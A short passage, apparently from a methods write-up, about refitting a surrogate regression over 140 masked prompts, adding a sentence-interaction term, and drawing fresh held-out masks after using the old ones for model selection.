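If the map passes, the shop can refit the surrogate to all 140 masked prompts, which lowers the standard error from 0.042 to about 0.037. If it fails and the errors suggest that two particular sentences interact, the shop can add that interaction to the regression and refit it to the same answers without paying for more. It would then need new held-out masks, because it used the old ones to choose the pair.
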